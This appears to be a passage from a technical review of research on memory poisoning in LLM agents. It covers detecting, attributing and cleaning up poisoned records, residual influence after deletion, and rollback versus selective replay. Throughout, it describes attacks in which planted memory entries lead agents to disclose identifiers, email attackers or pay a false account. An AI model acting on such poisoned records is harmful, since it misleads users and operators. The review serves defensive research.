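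The audit's clearest limit is the share of memory that is poisoned. In question answering with GPT-4o, the audit stopped every attack when poisoned records made up 20% of the memory, but attack success after the audit was 60% at a share of 25% and 90% at 50%. For the reasoning agent, it rose from 0% at a share of 15% to 86.7% at 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that when several poisoned records support the same behaviour, removing one doesn't change it, and records that agree with one another no longer stand out as contradictions. They recommend restoring or cleaning the whole memory in such cases.

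They define harm as a yes-or-no result, and their procedure uses one replay per record and event before adding up the scores. This can work for attacks that succeed nearly every time, but they don't calculate how many replays a weaker influence would need.

MemAudit is most useful to an operator before tracing begins. Given a wrong payment, it can propose M-207 as the cause. It doesn't search for the other payments, reports and emails that M-207 affected, and it uses replay to examine only the records that the known bad runs retrieved. Tan and colleagues also point out that the method can't help with failures that nobody notices. The forward search is meant to find those failures.

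### Blaming the model instead

Without a removal test, investigators may not look at memory at all. Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap. In their experiments, three reporting agents share a memory, and an attacker uploads a document to it that reads like an ordinary compliance policy. The agents cite the document as an authority and put forbidden identifiers in their reports. A company that finds the identifiers might conclude that the model is faulty and retrain it, but leave the document in memory.

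To see whether existing tools would do better, they took 64 failures that the planted documents had caused and applied three log-based methods that other researchers had developed for ordinary agent failures. One wrongly attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third returned "ambiguous" every time. The paper's abstract mentions only the first result, as if it described attribution tools in general. Together, the results suggest that none of the three methods reliably found the cause.

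Ahad and colleagues also argue formally that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same sequence of logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. An auditor therefore can't tell the two apart from the model's behaviour alone, but can if they are able to remove the document and run the agents again, because a misaligned model would go on disclosing identifiers.

Their own method runs the pipeline several times and takes a majority vote on whether the harm occurs. It then removes documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and identifies the first whose removal ends the harm. The harm recurred in 24 of 25 attack scenarios, and the method found the planted document in 21 of those 24. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, though with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%.

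All three misses involved health records and gpt-oss-20b, which kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to pick up clinical vocabulary from stored material, and some of their runs without poison showed similar behavior. But their pipeline also writes each session's reports back into memory, so the reports may have acted as derived records. Removing only the root document could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

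The majority vote also hides partial effects. The method would usually miss a document that raises the rate of harm from 60% to 90%, because most runs are harmful with or without it. And since the method removes one document at a time, it would miss two copies of a document if either were enough to cause the harm. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attack spread over several documents would require searching combinations.

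### Ranking suspects without replay

Replays cost money, so it would help to know where to start. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds a graph from the log of a multi-agent run and works backwards from the step where an error appeared. Its links represent consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and data that one action produced and another used. Without calling a language model, it then ranks the earlier steps by 17 features, such as how early a step came and how many later steps depend on it.

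AgentTrace ranked the correct step first in 94.9% of 550 synthetic runs, each with 8 to 15 steps and one planted fault. GPT-4 identified the correct step from the same logs in 68.5% of runs. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

The four features describing position in the run contributed most to the result, reaching 87.3% on their own. Wang had placed 60% of the faults in the second or third step, so favouring early steps was bound to do well. Wang replies that early decisions do shape everything after them, and the full method also found 92.7% of the faults from the seventh step onwards. Nobody has shown that the weights would suit logs from a real company.

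AgentTrace is poorly suited to poisoned memory because its graph covers a single run, while the poisoned record came from an earlier one. At best, it could point to the step that retrieved the record. Each synthetic run had exactly one cause, and 12 of the 28 failures were runs with more than one plausible cause. The method also assumes accurate logs and can't supply a missing link. Its ranking could still help an operator decide which step of a long run to test first by replay.

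### What the order of tool calls can show

Leong tested an even simpler method, which was to check whether the sequence of tool calls alone is enough to detect the attack. An attacker who has planted a forwarding rule in memory needs the agent to look up the rule before it sends the email. The detector therefore flags any session in which the agent recalled a fact before sending an email. It uses only the names and order of the calls, not what the memory returned or who received the email.

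In the first test, which covered 2,520 sessions with nine models, all with poison in memory, the rule flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and only 40 of the 601 sessions in which the attack had failed, for an AUC of 0.956. The AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For a yes-or-no rule, it is the average of the share of successful attacks it flagged (97.9%) and the share of failed attacks it left unflagged (93.3%). A classifier with 19 features reached an AUC of 0.990.

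But every session, including those in the comparison group, contained poison, so the test measured whether the detector could distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Leong then collected 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which agents emailed their team and could consult stored deadlines and contacts. The detector raised false alarms in 24.7% of sessions where looking up memory was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. It flagged every harmless session in which the agent recalled a fact before sending an email, and none of the rest. An agent that checks a deadline and then emails its team makes the same calls as one that looks up an attacker's address and emails the attacker.

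If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, the detector would catch 98 of them. Even at its lowest false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 2,445 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the model and the memory tool. GPT-4.1 rarely caused false alarms when it had to recall facts by exact name, because it sent harmless emails without checking memory. With a search tool, it searched memory first in 33 of 40 harmless tasks.

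An earlier version of the paper recommended the rule as a first filter, followed by a check of the recipient. Leong tested that combination and withdrew the recommendation. A check for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, and the rule and the check together still flagged 58. In the current version, Leong states that the signature is not a deployable detector and withdraws a test on newer models whose figures nobody could regenerate from the released files. The 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table of those 22 did as well as the 19-feature classifier.

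One result that still holds is that, in experiments where the agent could obtain the poisoned content only through a logged memory call, all 289 successful attacks had such a call before the harmful action. If a system logs every route from memory to the model, an operator can therefore exclude any run with no memory call before the action in question. Leong cautions that this evidence is limited, because the 289 successes come from only 87 distinct set-ups and no single planned test was large enough to rule out exceptions in up to 10% of cases. When the software added the poisoned content to the context automatically, attacks succeeded without any logged call, so this rule doesn't apply to an agent like Hermes.

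The presence of a call is much weaker evidence. In one test of such unlogged delivery, the agent recalled harmless facts before sending the email in 12 of 40 successful attacks, so the log pointed to the wrong record. The order of calls can also mislead. In 140 of 324 sessions with GPT-4.1, the model appears to have requested several tools in a single response, which the log listed one after another. A recall listed before an email in such a log may have returned its result only after the model had written the email. Run records should therefore note which model response each call came from.

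### Effects in real workloads

All of these experiments use attacks with a recognisable target. In MemAudit's question-answering test, a harmful answer was one of four letters that the attack had introduced, and in the shopping test the harmful result was a completed purchase of one product. Removal tests can establish cause quite convincingly here, because the harmful result almost never occurs by accident. The same is true of a wrong account number. Removal tests would be less convincing for a false note that a supplier is unreliable, since it might make the agent's reports slightly harsher for months without producing a single sentence that anyone could count as harmful.

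None of the experiments measured how much a poisoned record typically influences outputs in ordinary office work, and the size of that influence determines whether an operator needs five replays or several hundred. It's also unknown how often real poison exists in several copies, or how many past runs a company could still recreate after a few months of changes to its models and tools. If an operator removes every suspect record and the output doesn't change, the poison may have been harmless in that run, or the operator may have missed a copy.

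## What remains after a late deletion

A copy that the operator missed can also affect future runs. Suppose the operator discovers and deletes M-207 on 5 October. In the twelve weeks since the July payment, the agent has had many chances to save the false account number elsewhere, and any surviving copy could lead the agent to send another payment to account 0193. *Residual influence* means the effects of a poisoned record that continue after its deletion.

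### Where the influence can survive

The table lists the places an operator should check. It mentions *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Many memory systems search by comparing embeddings.

| Place | How the influence gets there | Does deleting the root reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | The memory system condenses a session in which the agent read the root | No, someone has to rewrite or delete the summary |
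| Copied records | The agent acts on the root and saves what it did, or the system merges the root into another record | No, each copy is a separate record |
| Embeddings and indexes | The system computes search entries from the root's text | Only if the software also deletes or recomputes those entries |
| Caches | Software keeps a tool result, or the model server keeps its intermediate results | No, the cache has to expire or someone has to clear it |
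| Learned procedures | The agent turns a run that followed the root into a reusable skill | No |
| Other agents' stores | An agent passes the content on in a message or file, and the recipient saves it | No, unless the agents share one store, and then it removes only the root |
| Backups | A scheduled backup copies the store while the root is in it | No, and restoring the backup brings the root back |
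| Model weights | Developers train a model on the agent's conversations or outputs | No, the model needs retraining or an unlearning method |

One memory system can hold the poison in several of these places, so the poison may still be stored even when a search doesn't return it. Memora stores short facts and links them to full accounts of the sessions they came from. In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, the poisoned session wasn't among the direct search results, but the software followed a link from a harmless fact and put the session into the context. In a run with Graphiti, the system had stored the poison word for word in its account of the session, but the search returned extracted facts that left it out.

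The cached results on a model server, described earlier, are also a risk after a deletion. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that an agent can decide differently when it reuses a cached state than when the system recomputes that state from the same visible text. The cached state carries information from the context in which the system built it. Clearing caches after a deletion is safer than waiting for them to expire.

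For learned procedures, the survey cites an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) with an agent that kept distilling new skills from its own work. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it, and required perfect knowledge of which skills came from which.

Lin and colleagues require a memory restored from a backup to match the earlier state with all later deletions and access decisions applied. The operator therefore needs to keep a list of deletions outside the memory store, because restoring the store would also restore an old version of any list inside it.

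Cleaning the memory store does little to remove invalid material from a model already trained on it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) took a language model fine-tuned on records of tool use and measured how completely it suppressed material that had since become invalid. The score was 8.7% before any repair and 12.5% after cleaning only the store. Unlearning (further training meant to remove specific material) raised the score to 85.7% when used alone, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information from the store. Doing both brought suppression to 86.4% and the use of outdated information to zero. Retraining on the remaining data scored 91.8% and took 8.4 times as much computing as unlearning. Since that retraining left the invalid material out, the missing eight points are probably due more to the measure than to leftover influence.

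### Original entries and their descendants

Yang and colleagues separated originals from descendants in MemoryDojo by comparing snapshots of the memory store from before and after the session in which the agent first read the poison. For each later task in which the agent retrieved poison, they checked which kind it had retrieved. The table gives the shares for attacks not tuned to the memory system and, after the slash, for tuned ones.

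| System | Originals only | Both | Descendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% / 37.2% | 31.7% / 49.6% | 8.0% / 13.3% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% / 62.7% | 12.7% / 19.8% | 5.5% / 17.5% |
| Letta | 77.3% / 46.5% | 21.0% / 52.9% | 1.7% / 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% / 53.9% | 21.0% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 4.3% |
| Memora | 62.4% / 47.7% | 31.1% / 39.8% | 6.6% / 12.5% |

An operator might delete all the originals just before one of these tasks. If the agent would have retrieved only originals, its context would then probably be clean, although the search might fill the gap with a copy it had ranked lower. If the agent would have retrieved a descendant, the poison would still reach its context. By this reasoning, deleting the originals would have prevented none of the exposures in the last two columns, which make up 37–63% of the total for tuned attacks. Yang and colleagues didn't delete anything, so this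 is an inference from what the agents retrieved.

The shares are also averages over all the tasks that followed the attack, and the researchers don't report how the balance changed from one task to the next. In the first task after the attack, every poisoned entry is an original by definition, so the share of exposures that involve descendants starts at zero and must exceed the average in some later tasks. These sequences averaged fewer than nine tasks, which is too short to show how high the share would climb over months of use.

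In the longest sequences, which mixed different kinds of work, the attack's success rate changed over time much as retrieval did. In four of the five systems, the agent carried out the attack less often late in the sequence than in the first ten tasks after the poisoning. With Letta, it did so in about 15% of tasks throughout. These figures combine originals and descendants, so a falling success rate doesn't mean that deleting the original would now be enough.

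### Withdrawing everything derived from the root

Zhao and colleagues propose removing the descendants along with the root. Their *affected cascade* consists of the invalid records and every stored item (record, cached result, summary or skill) that the forward search finds from them. The search follows only influence links, which run from an item to those it helped to produce, and ignores links between items on similar topics.

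The software withdraws the whole cascade before it repairs anything, so the agent can't retrieve any of it. In a test without this step, the repair took about half as long, but every affected item stayed available in the meantime.

After the withdrawal, the software can rerun a calculation, rewrite a summary or procedure from sources outside the cascade, apply unlearning to a trained skill, or leave an item out for good. A rebuilt item returns to service only if it passes a set of tests and all the rebuilt items it depends on have passed too. Because repairs cost time and model calls, the software chooses the set of items that maximises

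Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ),

where wᵢ is the value of repairing item i, cᵢ is the cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The set can't include an item without the repaired items it needs. A standard graph algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

The tests on rebuilt items have to be thorough. A check of the format alone wrongly passed 88.6% of items, and a check of whether tasks still worked wrongly passed 29.8%. Relying on the task check is especially a problem with poison, because a procedure with a malicious step can still complete its task.

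In the supplier example, the software would withdraw both M-207 and M-231, then try to rewrite M-231 from its other two parents, the invoice email and the bank receipt. But the receipt also names account 0193, because the payment went there. The software would treat the receipt as a clean source unless the lineage showed that the payment depended on M-207.

A late deletion often leaves too little to rebuild from. Zhao and colleagues tested repairs on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, and MemoryArena, a benchmark of long-running tasks. Attempting every possible repair restored 24.6% of the candidates on ToolBench and 5.5% on MemoryArena, where most items needed the deleted record as an input. Choosing repairs by the resources they required restored nearly as many, 22.4% and 5.1%, using a little over 60% of the resources. An operator who cleans up thoroughly should expect to lose most of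 what the agent derived from the root.

That loss is much smaller when the agent summarises a few turns at a time instead of whole sessions. Lin and colleagues report results for LinEra, a system by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) that makes every recorded descendant of a deleted source unreadable. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on a question-answering test fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

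### Six memory systems left to themselves

Zhao and colleagues also tested what six memory systems (Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, TierMem, A-MEM and O-Mem) do under their own update and retrieval rules when a source becomes invalid. None of them withdraws the source's descendants. The researchers measured the share of the affected cascade that the agent could still retrieve afterwards.

| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
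|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the source | 69.8–88.7% | 73.9–89.6% |
| Someone corrects the source | 76.5–88.9% | 78.1–90.1% |
| A tool or its interface changes | 89.1–93.1% | 88.4–94.3% |

The paper's headline range of 69.8% to 94.3% covers all three kinds of event. An operator with a poisoned record would delete it, and for deletion alone the range is 69.8% to 89.6%. The cascade includes the root, which a deletion should remove, so the share of descendants left behind may be higher than these figures.

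After deletions, between 92.4% and 99.5% of later actions still used invalid information. Doing nothing scored 100% on the same measure, so the measure must count only actions that relied on affected items in the first place. The figures therefore don't mean that nearly everything an agent does after a deletion is wrong.

These tests covered existing designs under ordinary deletions, corrections and interface changes. They did not include an attack or a determined clean-up in which an operator searched the stores for copies. The task scores in the paper are also weak evidence of how well the agents worked, because Zhao and colleagues calculated them based on which items were missing or outdated.

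MemoRepair left 0% of the cascade available. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the design whenever the lineage is complete, since the software withdraws everything the links lead to. Their test with some of the links removed at random is more informative.

| Links lost | Cascade still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A simple model gives nearly the same numbers. If a single chain of k links connects an item to the root, and each link is missing with probability p, the search fails to reach the item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With k = 19, this gives 9.1%, 17.4%, 31.9% and 62.3%. But Zhao and colleagues describe cascades of a few items to tens of items, for which 19 links is a very long chain, and they don't explain why the loss multiplies so strongly. In a memory where most descendants are one or two links from the root,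 losing 1% of the links would leave about 1–2% of the descendants available. The multiplier of 18 probably depends heavily on how the researchers built their graph, although the same rate of missing links will always cause the search to miss more items when chains are longer.

### Records marked invalid but kept

An operator who wants to keep M-207 as evidence might mark it invalid instead of erasing it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems keep invalidated records away from the agent. They stored an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule letting one reviewer approve a software release and a later rule forbidding this. They then asked an ordinary question on the subject and passed the search results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models,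 with ten attempts at each combination.

In one version, the researchers wrote both policies into the store themselves and marked the old one invalid where the system allowed it. In the other, they supplied plain text that mentioned the change and relied on the software to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

| System | Researchers wrote the records | Software had to notice the change |
|---|---|---|
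| Graphiti | returned the old policy, ranked first | marked it invalid in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | not possible through its interface | marked it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications |
| mem0 | withheld it by default | marked it in none |
| langmem | deleted it | marked it in none |
| cognee | deleted it | marked it in none |

The middle column is closer to the operator's situation, because the operator already knows the record is bad. Only Graphiti failed there under its default settings, so the abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too broad. The claim in the paper's conclusion, that no system enforces it in every case, is more accurate.

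With Graphiti, agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of attempts. With mem0, the rate was 42.1%, but only after the researchers changed the setting that hides expired records. An instruction to ignore superseded facts lowered the combined rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, since nothing in the text indicated which policy was out of date. Filtering invalid records out of the search results reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 attempts.

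Most of the old policies were rules the organisation had once followed, so this wasn't a test of poisoned memory either. One scenario came closer, with a stored instruction to grant access. Agents followed it in 63.9% of attempts across the two systems, and never when the filter was on.

### What the agent saved before the deletion

The filter succeeded completely in a test where agents never wrote to memory. Of these experiments, a further one with Graphiti comes closest to a late deletion. Shen and colleagues let an agent act on the old policy, stored its decision as a new record, and only then filtered out the old policy. They then gave related tasks to new agents at three later steps.

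When the researchers wrote the decision into the store themselves, the new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs at the three steps, with the filter on throughout. When they submitted the decision through Graphiti's normal process, the new agents did so in 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8% of runs. The software kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded without being told to. The decision stayed active in the other 22 runs, and the next agent acted unsafely in 19 of them.

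The lower rates describe Graphiti's own behaviour, while the higher ones apply to applications that deliberately save their agents' decisions. The accounts assistant in the supplier example is one of these applications. It wrote "N uses account 0193" at the end of the July run, and a filter on M-207 would not withhold that note.

Asking another agent to check the first one helps little if both read the same store. Without a filter, a reviewing agent with its own question made the same unsafe choice in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had gone wrong. This fell to 81.7% when the first agent's decision was not saved, so saving the decision raised a rate that was already high. In a smaller test with simulated tools, a second agent repeated the first one's dangerous action in 42 of 62 runs, and in 13 of 62 when the researchers filtered out the old policy before the second agent read the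 store.

### Deletion for privacy and deletion after an attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), studied what remains when a user asks an agent to forget something. They are not the Chen and colleagues who built MemSecBench. They hid random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in 50 conversation histories, stored these in their own memory pipeline, and tried to make the agent reveal the codes after different kinds of deletion. Their *Forgetting Residue Score* is the share of codes the agent still revealed. The table shows the results when the agent summarised each session as a list of key facts.

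| Deletion mode | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Remove the code from the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrite the summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the code from every layer and drop empty entries | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the code with a redaction marker in every layer | 0% | 0% |

Most summaries in the second row had already lost the code, and cleaning the original messages had no measurable effect on the ones that still contained it, so the row does not show that the deletion was 80% successful. When the agent stored the messages without summarising them, the same deletion lowered the score from 79% to zero with Gemma and from 70% to zero with GPT-4o-mini.

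Poison would probably survive in summaries more often than these codes did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that summarising mainly removed exact strings, while facts the model could paraphrase persisted. In MemoryDojo, four of the five systems stored a recognisable version of an untuned poison in about 98% of cases. The researchers looked only for exact matches in what the agent said, and left embeddings and caches for later work. A leftover embedding can't instruct the agent, because the model reads text, but it might affect which records a search returns.

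Success also means something different for a privacy deletion than for cleanup after an attack. A privacy deletion has failed if anyone can recover the data, even from a log that the agent never reads. After an attack, the operator may want to keep that log as evidence. Conversely, a paraphrase of the poison may pass a privacy test because it reveals no private string, but still lead the agent to the wrong account.

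Singh and Singhal (2026) studied the response to an attack. According to their conference abstract, unauthorised behaviour continued after they patched the vulnerable component, replaced the agent's credentials and restarted the agent. The restarted agent retrieved the same poisoned memory and acted on it again. The behaviour stopped only when they purged the memory. The abstract doesn't include numbers or how much they purged, so it's unclear from the abstract whether deleting the root alone would have been enough.

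### Checking that a deletion worked

Lin and colleagues name verification after deletion as one of the main gaps in research on memory security. They propose a condition that an operator could test, which is that the probability of a probe still bringing out the deleted content is no higher than ε, a limit chosen in advance. The operator must also choose beforehand which questions and tasks to use as probes and which parts of the system to cover. Running the probes before the deletion shows whether they can detect the content.

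If the limit ε is 5%, about 60 consecutive probes without a poisoned result are needed to be 95% confident that it holds. The probes must resemble the tasks in which the poison is likely to surface, because records can lie dormant, as they do in MemPoison.

Lin and colleagues describe two benchmarks that suggest further checks. MemCut, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether an ordinary search still finds the content, and separately whether a model can reconstruct it when given the surviving items directly. An operator who ran only the first test could mistake a record that ranks lower in the search results for one that is gone. After-DeleteBench, by Saleh and colleagues (2026), compares an agent that saw the content before its deletion with one that never saw it, which helps to separate the effects of the deleted content from answers that any agent might give. It also tests whether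 the agent writes the content back into memory.

An agent can pick up the same poison again if it can still access the email or PDF that carried it. The operator therefore also has to remove or block the source, and should rerun the probes after restoring any backup.

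## Experiments on rollback and selective replay

After finding M-207, its derived records and the document that carried the poison, the operator still has to repair the memory. Suppose the attacker altered M-207 on 20 June. By 5 October the store holds 500 records, 200 of them written by the agent since the attack. Six of those 200 derive from M-207, and several of the six also contain something true. The table shows what five kinds of repair would do. The numbers are invented.

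| Repair | Effect on the 500 records | What the operator needs | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the root | M-207 goes and the six derived records stay | the root's identifier | no run has used the root yet |
| Delete everything retrieved | every record that the affected runs retrieved goes, good or bad | a log of retrievals | the affected runs retrieved few records |
| Reset the store | all 500 go | nothing | the agent can rebuild its memory from another source, such as a customer database |
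| Roll back to 19 June | the 200 later records go, 194 of them good, and M-207 regains its old wording | a snapshot and the date of the attack | the operator discovers the poison within days |
| Selective replay | M-207 and the six derived records go, and the software rewrites what it can from clean inputs | complete links from the root to every derived record | the agent stores each fact separately |

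Deleting the original poisoned records can work very well early on. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted records from the store and ran the memory search again, more than 90% of the bad answers became clean for all three types of attack. Each case involved only one later task, so the poison had little chance to spread.

Deleting everything the affected runs retrieved misses derived records that none of them retrieved. If the agent wrote M-231 in July and never retrieved it afterward, M-231 would remain in memory.

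A rollback needs no lineage, but any root older than the snapshot survives it. To get the 194 good records back, the software can repeat all the work since 19 June, but it must leave out the malicious document or the agent will store the poison again. The operator could also restore the snapshot and readmit only the later records whose lineage leads entirely to clean sources. A missing link would then exclude a good record, whereas in selective replay it leaves poison in memory. None of the experiments below tested this combination.

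### A comparison on 150 constructed failures

Wang, Yu and colleagues built 150 cases in which a faulty memory record had already changed an agent's answer and had at least one other downstream effect. Only 42 cases involved poisoned records. In 34 others, an old record had survived an update that should have replaced it. The record belonged to a different user in another 34, and a summary had drifted from its sources in the remaining 40. Each repair method received the identifiers of the faulty records, so the experiment didn't test detection.

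A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained every required fact and none of the false ones. For each recovered case, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. If the answer was wrong this time, the case counted as a recurrence.

They compared their selective repair with resetting the store, deleting the retrieved records, and versions of MemAudit and AgentTrace. In another comparison, a language model read the failed run and wrote the repair plan itself. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The fourth column, which isn't in the paper, combines the second and third.

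| Method | Recovered | Recurred, of those recovered | Recovered and correct again, of 150 | Good records kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete retrieved records | 34.0% | 43.1% | 29 | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| MemAudit version | 32.0% | 29.2% | 34 | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| AgentTrace version | 60.7% | 34.1% | 60 | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Plan by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
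| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Selective repair with near-complete replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective repair produced the most correct answers at the first attempt, but the language model's plans left more cases still correct at the second, 102 against 94. The second attempt matters more to an operator who is repairing memory for future use, and near-complete replay did best on it. Near-complete replay repeated about 76% of the steps in each failed run instead of 12%, and used about four times as many model calls. For a single important incident, 24 calls is not many, but they would add up over hundreds of runs.

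Wang, Yu and colleagues left two of the five repairs out of this comparison: rolling back to an earlier snapshot, and deleting the known faulty records and asking again, which takes the least work. It's therefore unclear how much of the 85.3% came from tracing and replay and how much from deleting the right records.

### What recurred

The recurrence figure looks alarming for anyone dealing with an attack, but the breakdown by type of fault changes the picture.

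| Fault | Cases | Recovered | Recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned record | 42 | 34 | 0 |
| Outdated record | 34 | 32 | 25 |
| Another user's record | 34 | 24 | 3 |
| Drifted summary | 40 | 38 | 6 |

Outdated records caused 25 of the 34 recurrences, and poisoned records caused none. With only 34 recovered poisoning cases, however, the true recurrence rate for poison could be as high as 8%. The paper gives this breakdown only for selective repair, so it is unclear whether the language model's plans also did better on poison.

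Answers that lacked an expected fact also counted as recurrences, so a recurrence doesn't always mean that the fault came back. In the cases with outdated records, the correct new record had never reached the store, so deleting the old one could leave the agent with no answer. Missing facts probably also explain many of the failures after a reset, although the test kept the earlier turns of the failed session, which might have reintroduced some false details.

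In one shopping case, a poisoned record listed a shop's price for a product as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a competitor charging $66.95. Deleting the record removed the false price but didn't supply the true one, which the agent needed to compare the shops. Selective repair repeated the price comparison and got the right answer, while every other method in the main comparison failed. However, the tool in the test still returned the original prices, and an operator repeating the step in October would get October's prices.

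### Derived records were barely tested

These results provide little evidence about the problem that makes late discovery so hard. Of the 143 derived records, 141 passed the independent-support test and none went into quarantine. Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the memory repair they measured was mainly deleting the known faulty records and repeating the steps that had written them. Keeping 100% of the good records is also less impressive when the software removes hardly anything beyond the faulty records it was given.

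Replay did repair some derived records. In one travel case, another user's record listed the wrong airline for a flight, Qantas instead of ANA, and the agent copied the error into a summary of the booking. Selective repair replaced the summary. The language model's plan corrected the answer but left the summary in place, so the error returned.

The independent-support test made little difference overall. Without it, selective repair recovered four more cases and kept 98.6% of the good records. The test's main benefit was reducing model calls from 6.5 to 5.7 per case.

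An operator may also need to withdraw wrong conclusions that the agent reached before its final answer. The researchers scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 means a method withdrew exactly the affected claims. Selective repair scored 0.566 overall and 0.341 in the poisoned cases. GPT-4o's plans scored 0.946. Selective repair is therefore a poor guide to which earlier statements need correcting, even when it gets the final answer right.

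### Other models and other tasks

The gap between the two methods depended on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, 100 cases were correct at both attempts after selective repair and 99 after the language model's plan. With Qwen3.6-27B, 93 were correct after selective repair and 74 after the plan. Selective repair varied much less between models because fixed rules choose the steps to repeat, whereas a weaker model may write a worse plan. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-case difference with Gemini is not meaningful.

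Wang, Yu and colleagues also adapted 50 tasks from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark built from procedures and website navigation. All the faults were poisoned records, and 45 of the tasks contained two to four of them. Selective repair recovered 34 tasks, with two recurrences. The AgentTrace version recovered 27 with one recurrence, and the language model's plans recovered 13 with one. The plans removed only 61% of the faulty records, compared with all of them on the main benchmark. Deleting every retrieved record recovered five tasks and lost more than half of the good records.

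These 50 tasks are closer to a real attack than most of the 150. But they still supply the complete list of poisoned records in advance, and the software that runs the agent had logged which records and earlier steps each step cited.

### When selective replay is cheaper than rollback

Uyar compared selective replay with a rollback on eight tasks, each spread over four sessions. An agent read a malicious file in session one and did ordinary work in session two. After the repair, session three tested whether the attack still worked, and session four tested whether the agent remembered a useful fact from before the repair.

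Rollback restored a checkpoint and repeated everything after it, while selective replay repeated only the affected memory writes. Uyar tested both methods on separate memory records and on a *rolling summary*, a single text that the agent keeps updating.

| Method | Attack still works | Useful facts kept | Calls with separate records | Calls with a rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
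| Delete the root | no | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Reset the store | no | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Remove derived records without replay | no | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | no | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | no | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The call counts include the two follow-up sessions, which took eight calls even without a repair. On separate records, the repair added one call with selective replay and nine with a rollback. That gap should widen as more time passes after the attack, because a rollback repeats everything since the attack, while selective replay repeats only what the poison affected.

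Selective replay gained nothing when the memory was a rolling summary. Each version of the summary builds on the one before, so every version after the attack may contain some of the poison. The software treated individual writes as unsafe to repeat and fell back to a rollback every time. Whether selective replay is available therefore depends largely on the design of the memory, which an operator has to choose before an attack.

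The row for deleting the root is puzzling because, in the earlier experiments, removing only the original left the derived records in place. Here, deleting the root stopped the attack and also lost every useful fact, so Uyar's version must have removed more than the root. This result therefore doesn't show that the simple deletion in the first table would be enough.

In this comparison, a deterministic program replaced the language model, so the results are exactly repeatable but do not show how a real model behaves. The table covers only attacks with an openly stated instruction. Stealthier versions rarely persisted even without a repair, so there was little to measure.

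Uyar then ran two of the tasks three times each with a real model, qwen2.5:14b. In one, a malicious file contained an instruction to consult a restricted document about travel expenses, and the agent saved the instruction as a note along with a true fact about reimbursement. Selective replay removed four stored items and repeated two writes. Afterwards the agent used the public policy and still remembered the fact. All six runs with selective replay succeeded, and all six without repair failed. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, and they came from only two tasks. Uyar didn't run a rollback with the real model, and describes the attempts with summaries as unstable.

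### Rolling back the whole store

An operator can roll back only if the memory system has kept earlier versions. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a complete snapshot of the memory at every write. To roll back, the software restores the chosen snapshot and discards all later ones. The agent then reads only from the restored version.

Taking a snapshot at every write lets the operator restore the memory to its state just before the poisoned write, but it takes a lot of space. If each write adds one record, the snapshots for a store that has grown to 5,000 records will hold about 12.5 million record copies in total. Daily snapshots would need far less space, but rolling back to one could lose up to a day of good records even if the operator noticed the attack immediately.

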